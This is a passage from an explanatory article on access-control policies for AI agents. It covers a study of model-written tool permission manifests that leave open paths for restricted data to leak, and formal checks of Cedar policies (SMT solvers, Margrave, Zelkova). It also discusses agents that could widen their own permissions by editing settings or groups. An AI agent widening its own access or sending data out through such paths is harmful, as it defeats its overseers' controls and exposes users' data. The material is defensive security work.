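| Claude models only: allowed too much | 27 of 57 | 0 of 57 |

The written policy roughly halved the number of overly wide permissions but didn't reduce the most dangerous kind. Errors clustered strongly by model. Karunanithi estimates that, with the written policy, 60 decisions by models like these carry about the same risk as five independent ones. At an error rate of 8%, that gives a 35% chance of an open path. The estimate depends heavily on the mix of models, since much of the clustering comes from the gap between the Claude models and the weakest local ones.

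Karunanithi then tried 114 real tools from the MCP servers of GitHub, PostHog, LaunchDarkly and Sentry. OpenAPPA's developers had already written rules for these tools, 93 of which returned restricted data. Without the written policy, the models' manifests blocked 88.7% of attacks on average, but 9 of the 15 catalogs had an open path. With the policy, they blocked slightly fewer attacks, 87.5%, but only 6 catalogs had an open path. This happened because two local models made 155 of the 175 errors with the policy. One of the six open catalogs came from a Claude model that made a single mistake and blocked 92 of 93 attacks.

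An open path may not lead to a leak. The study doesn't measure how often an agent would take such a path, whether an attacker could find it, or whether another safeguard would stop the data. It also doesn't cover how much legitimate work the manifests would block, or other mistakes in them, such as wrong limits on what a tool may pass along. The models wrote each manifest in one attempt and nobody reviewed it, so the error rates don't measure how well a careful team would do.

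Whether a test finds an open path depends partly on which destinations it covers. In the simulations, Karunanithi also spread the errors across web, email and file destinations in the proportions the models had produced without the written policy. Testing only web addresses then revealed an open path in 30% of 200-tool catalogs, while testing email and files as well revealed one in 99%. The company in the salary example could pass the web-only test and still email its payroll to the subscribers.

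## Checking a set of rules before it is used

A test covers only the requests someone thought to include. The send_email tool accepts any address, so no list of test emails can cover every call the office assistant might make. But a Cedar policy is a condition on requests, and a program can analyze all the requests that meet it without running the agent.

As before, *A*(*P*) is the set of requests that policy *P* allows.

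| Question | In terms of sets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy allow any request in class *C*? | Is *A*(*P*) ∩ *C* empty? | Can the assistant ever delete a record that a lawsuit needs? |
| Do two versions allow the same requests? | Is *A*(*P*) = *A*(*P*′)? | Did tidying up the rules change anything? |
| Does rule *r* have any effect? | Does *A*(*P*) change if *r* is removed? | Does personnel's two-year condition still limit deletions? |
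| Do a permit and a forbid conflict? | Does any request match both? | Does legal's rule cancel personnel's? |

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes five checks that an Amazon service runs on Cedar policies. Two of them test whether a single policy denies every request or allows every request. The other three compare two policies, testing whether one allows everything the other does, whether both allow the same requests, and whether they have no allowed request in common. To find out whether a policy allows any request in a given class, a policy author can write a second policy that allows exactly that class and run the last check on the pair.

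An overlap between a permit rule and a forbid rule is usually deliberate, because forbid rules exist to limit permit rules. The open-source tool described in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* therefore reports a conflict only when forbid rules completely cancel a permit rule. In AWS's example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the first rule never takes effect.

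The tool also reports "shadowed" permits, which have no effect because another permit already allows every request they cover. These reports can reveal an unintended permission. For example, if IT permits deleting any record, personnel's permit to delete applications over two years old is shadowed, and personnel learns from the report that newer applications can be deleted too.

### How rules become formulas

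An SMT solver ("satisfiability modulo theories") looks for strings, numbers, sets and other values that satisfy a formula, or shows that there are none. Cutler and colleagues built a symbolic compiler that turns Cedar rules into such formulas:

1. It creates an unknown for each part of the request, and unknown functions for stored data, such as which teams a user belongs to.
2. It translates each rule into a condition on these unknowns.
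3. It joins the conditions by Cedar's decision rule (at least one permit and no forbid).
4. It adds the question. To compare two policies, it asks for a request that one allows and the other doesn't.

If the solver finds values for which the two policies give different results, the tool turns them into an example request. If it shows that no such values exist, the policies are guaranteed to allow exactly the same requests, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain in *How We Built Cedar*.

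Cutler and colleagues demonstrate a comparison on their to-do application. One rule permits every user to create lists and to see which lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. A developer replaces both with a single permit that makes an exception for interns. Write *c* for "the action is creating a list", *g* for "the action is viewing one's own lists" and *i* for "the user is an intern". For these two actions, the versions are:

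- Original: (*c* ∨ *g*) ∧ ¬(*i* ∧ *c*)
- Rewrite: (*c* ∨ *g*) ∧ ¬*i*

The formulas differ when *g* and *i* are both true. As an example, the tool returns a request by Aaron, an intern, to see his own lists. The original allows this request and the rewrite denies it. Limiting the exception to creating lists makes the two formulas equivalent.

| Request | Original | Rewrite | Corrected rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
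| Other user creates a list | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Other user views own lists | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Intern creates a list | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Intern views own lists | Allow | Deny | Allow |

The comparison leaves out the application's rule that permits administrators to do anything. With that rule included, the corrected rewrite would be wrong too. The original stops an administrator who is also an intern from creating a list, but the corrected rewrite doesn't, because an exception limits only the permit it is attached to. A comparison therefore has to include every rule that will be in force.

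An edit that looks stricter can also widen access. In another of AWS's examples, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone adds a condition to the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The tool labels the new version "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds.

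### Sound, complete and decidable

Three properties determine how far an author can trust such an answer:

- **Sound:** if the analysis reports that a property holds, no request violates it.
- **Complete:** if the analysis reports a violation, a request that violates the property exists, so there are no false alarms.
- **Decidable:** some procedure always finishes with the correct answer.

Cutler and colleagues restricted Cedar to get all three. The language has no general loops, and its integers have a fixed size. A policy must also pass the validator before analysis, so that every value has a known type when the compiler runs.

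Groups were harder to handle because Cedar doesn't allow membership loops, such as team A being inside team B while B is inside A. If the formula left this condition out, the solver could return an impossible example that contains a loop. But stating the condition for every possible team makes the problem undecidable, and solvers then run out of time or return "unknown". The compiler instead states it only for the finite set of users, teams and resources that the rules can refer to, since others can't affect the decision.

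Torlak used Lean to prove that the five checks are sound and complete, assuming the solver is correct. Amazon's production service runs a Rust version, which its developers test against the Lean version every day but haven't proved correct. In a trial on eight sample applications, a typical query took under 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

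The guarantee also depends on the schema, which lists the application's actions and kinds of data. Suppose a developer merges two permits, one for writing to a code repository and one for sorting its issues, into a single permit that lists both actions. The two versions are equivalent as long as the schema has no narrower actions grouped under these two. If someone later adds one, only the merged permit covers it. The check therefore has to run again after a schema change, even if the rules haven't changed.

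### Margrave and Zelkova

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, a tool for policies written in a subset of XACML. Margrave turns a policy into a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the request that ends in permit, deny or not applicable. It merges identical branches, which usually keeps the diagram small.

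Margrave can check a policy against a stated property. It can also list every request whose outcome differs between two versions of a policy, which Fisler and colleagues call change-impact analysis. In their example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and mistakenly gives them all the rights of faculty. Margrave finds eight changes that grant access, four of them involving external grades. An administrator who knows that only faculty should assign external grades could spot the mistake, even if nobody had written the restriction down.

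Amazon's Zelkova tool uses SMT solvers to check the rules that control access to the company's cloud services. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes its basic check, which is whether one policy is no more permissive than another. Users write the property they want to check as a boundary policy, which sets an upper or lower limit on what the real policy allows.

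Suppose policy *X* lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. Policy *Y* lets everyone read the whole course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova confirms that *Y* allows everything *X* does. But *Y* also lets strangers read the answers and the class roster, so it fails if *X* is the upper limit on access.

| Tool | Method | Guarantee | Present use |
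|---|---|---|---|
| Margrave | Decision diagrams | Sound for part of XACML | A later version has public documentation |
| Zelkova | SMT solver | Sound but not complete | About a billion calls a day |
| Cedar's compiler | SMT solver | Sound and complete | Amazon services, including AgentCore, and open-source tools |

Wildcards in Amazon's cloud rules make the rules very hard to analyze in the worst case, but Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes how AWS's IAM Access Analyzer now uses related methods to summarize who has access to a resource.

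Cedar's comparison tool serves much the same purpose as Margrave's change-impact analysis, but AWS's published examples show only one status for each action. Margrave can return a specific case, which is easier for a person to judge. For example, in Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, comparing two versions of a conference's rules returns the case of a reviewer assigned a paper with which they have a conflict of interest.

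### When a tool call can change the permissions

These checks treat the rules as fixed. But a coding agent may be able to edit its own settings file, and an office assistant may have a tool that adds people to groups. The company then needs to know whether some series of permitted calls could eventually give someone a right they shouldn't have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *On Protection in Operating Systems* (journal version 1976), called this the safety problem and proved that no general procedure can solve it.

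Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over that object. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, can add or remove rights and create or delete subjects and objects.

The proof, which Rothstein (2005) outlines in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result*, makes such a system imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

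1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject has a right over the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
2. The symbol in a square becomes a right that its subject has over itself. The subject for the square that the machine is reading has another right, which represents the machine's current state.
3. Each step of the machine becomes a command that replaces some of these rights. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a subject.
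4. The right that the company is worried about represents the halting state, so a subject acquires it exactly when the machine halts.

A procedure that solved every safety problem could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing had proved impossible.

Some restrictions make the problem decidable. If no command can create subjects or objects, there are finitely many possible tables, and a program can explore them all. With three agents, four files and two kinds of right, there are at most 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 tables.

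Limiting each command to one operation also works, because a command then can't create a subject and attach it to the tape in the same step. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects an error in the original proof of how hard this case is. A ban on removing rights is not enough by itself, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

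Restricting how subjects pass rights to each other can make a set of rules quick to check. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* describes a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder that can be checked in time proportional to its size.

An agent platform can easily lack these restrictions, since agents may create files, groups and other agents without a fixed limit. The theorem shows only that no single procedure can check every platform, so it may still be possible to check a particular one. The simplest precaution is to forbid agents from changing rules, groups or settings through any tool. Another is to check each change before it takes effect, as Progent does with updates to its policies.

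Cedar's checks avoid part of the problem because they cover every arrangement of users and groups that fits the schema, not just the current one. If a property passes, it stays true however an agent rearranges the groups, as long as the rules and schema don't change. But many sensible properties fail. Suppose personnel may read salary files, and the property to check is that outside subscribers can't. The solver can find a case in which a subscriber has joined the personnel team, and this counts as a violation even if nobody in the company could add a subscriber to that team.

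*Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2006) models how a policy's environment changes over time and identifies several questions about this changing environment that remain decidable.

### Obligatory but not permitted

Policies that contain obligations can also fail by requiring an act that they don't permit. Gelfond and Lobo's Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), introduced in 2008 for agents in changing environments, can represent this conflict. Its rules make an action permitted, not permitted, obligatory or not obligatory, either strictly or "normally". Policy writers can also give one "normal" rule priority over another.

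*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) explains how a program translates these rules and a description of the current situation into answer set programming. A solver then computes answer sets, which are sets of conclusions that don't contradict each other. If it finds none, the policy is inconsistent. If one rule normally permits an action, another normally prohibits it, and neither has priority, the solver finds two answer sets, which shows that the policy is ambiguous.

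Standard deontic logic rules out an act that is both obligatory and not permitted, but AOPL treats the two ideas separately. For an action *e*, one answer set can therefore contain both

obl(*e*) and ¬permitted(*e*).

The solver doesn't treat it as a contradiction when the rules both permit and forbid the same action, so a checker has to look for these conflicts. It can use an extra rule that reports any action that is both permitted and forbidden.

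This would still miss the obligatory notification in AgenticRei's software policy. No rule forbids the notification, but default deny blocks it because no rule permits it. AOPL's term for an action that no rule permits or forbids is "underspecified". When agents run under default deny, a checker should therefore report every obligatory action that lacks an explicit permission, as well as any that a rule prohibits.

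Tummala and Inclezan add penalties for breaking rules, so that an agent can choose the least harmful plan when it can't reach its goal without breaking one. In their traffic example, a self-driving car goes down a "do not enter" street in both of two plans, for a penalty of 3 points. In one plan it also drives at 65 mph where the limit is 45, which adds 3 more. An earlier system rated the plans equally because they had the same number of steps. Penalties may suit a rescue vehicle, but they are a poor substitute for access control because the agent can still do what the rule forbids.

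Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, use the penalties to explain an agent's choices. When a user questions a decision made by their hospital nurse scheduling program, the program works out what would have happened otherwise and looks for penalties, such as one for a short-staffed shift. This could help a rule's author notice that the rule has an unexpected effect, but only if someone asks about a decision the rule influenced.

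### Writing down the intended policy

If a tool reports that a new version of the rules allows more requests, someone still has to decide whether the company wants to allow the additional ones. No solver can work out the intended policy from the rules, because the rules may be wrong. People can write down the intended policy in several ways.

| What people provide | What a program can check | What can go wrong |
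|---|---|---|
| Invariants, such as "no outsider may open a salary file" | Every possible request | Nobody states an important invariant |
| Test requests with the correct answers | Those requests | The policy gives a wrong answer to another request |
| Approval of the differences between two versions | Every decision that changed | Both versions contain the same mistake |
| Forbidden sequences | Series of calls | Nobody lists the harmful sequence |

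Invariants cover the most requests with the least writing. Vatsa and colleagues note that policy authors can express many requirements as Cedar policies, without learning a second language. But Fisler and colleagues warn that a list of properties is rarely complete.

Invariants can also conflict with each other. In the university example, one invariant lets members of faculty families receive grades, while another prevents anyone from both assigning and receiving them. A professor married to another professor falls under both. Margrave finds the case, but the university has to decide which invariant to relax.

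A manager can judge test requests more easily than formulas. Martin and Xie (2007), in *Automated Test Generation for Access Control Policies via Change-Impact Analysis*, say that writing test requests by hand is tedious and often leaves parts of a policy untested. They therefore generate the requests automatically, though someone still has to know the correct answers. A solver could also choose requests that help settle what an ambiguous sentence means. If "The assistant may email or archive reports for managers" has two readings, the solver could find a request that is allowed under only one of them, such as a clerk asking the assistant to archive the sales report. The manager's answer would then rule out one reading.

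Cedar's analysis can't check for the salary report because that requires a statement about a sequence of requests, and the analysis covers only one request at a time. Agenra can check a policy revision against forbidden sequences, and ChainFuzzer tests the applications themselves for dangerous sequences.

A rule author can't list every harmful sequence of calls, but can forbid many of them at once by naming a source and a sink, as in "nothing derived from a salary file may reach the outside list". Personnel's phrase "for internal reports" meant nearly the same thing, but no program could check it until someone specified which recipients count as internal.
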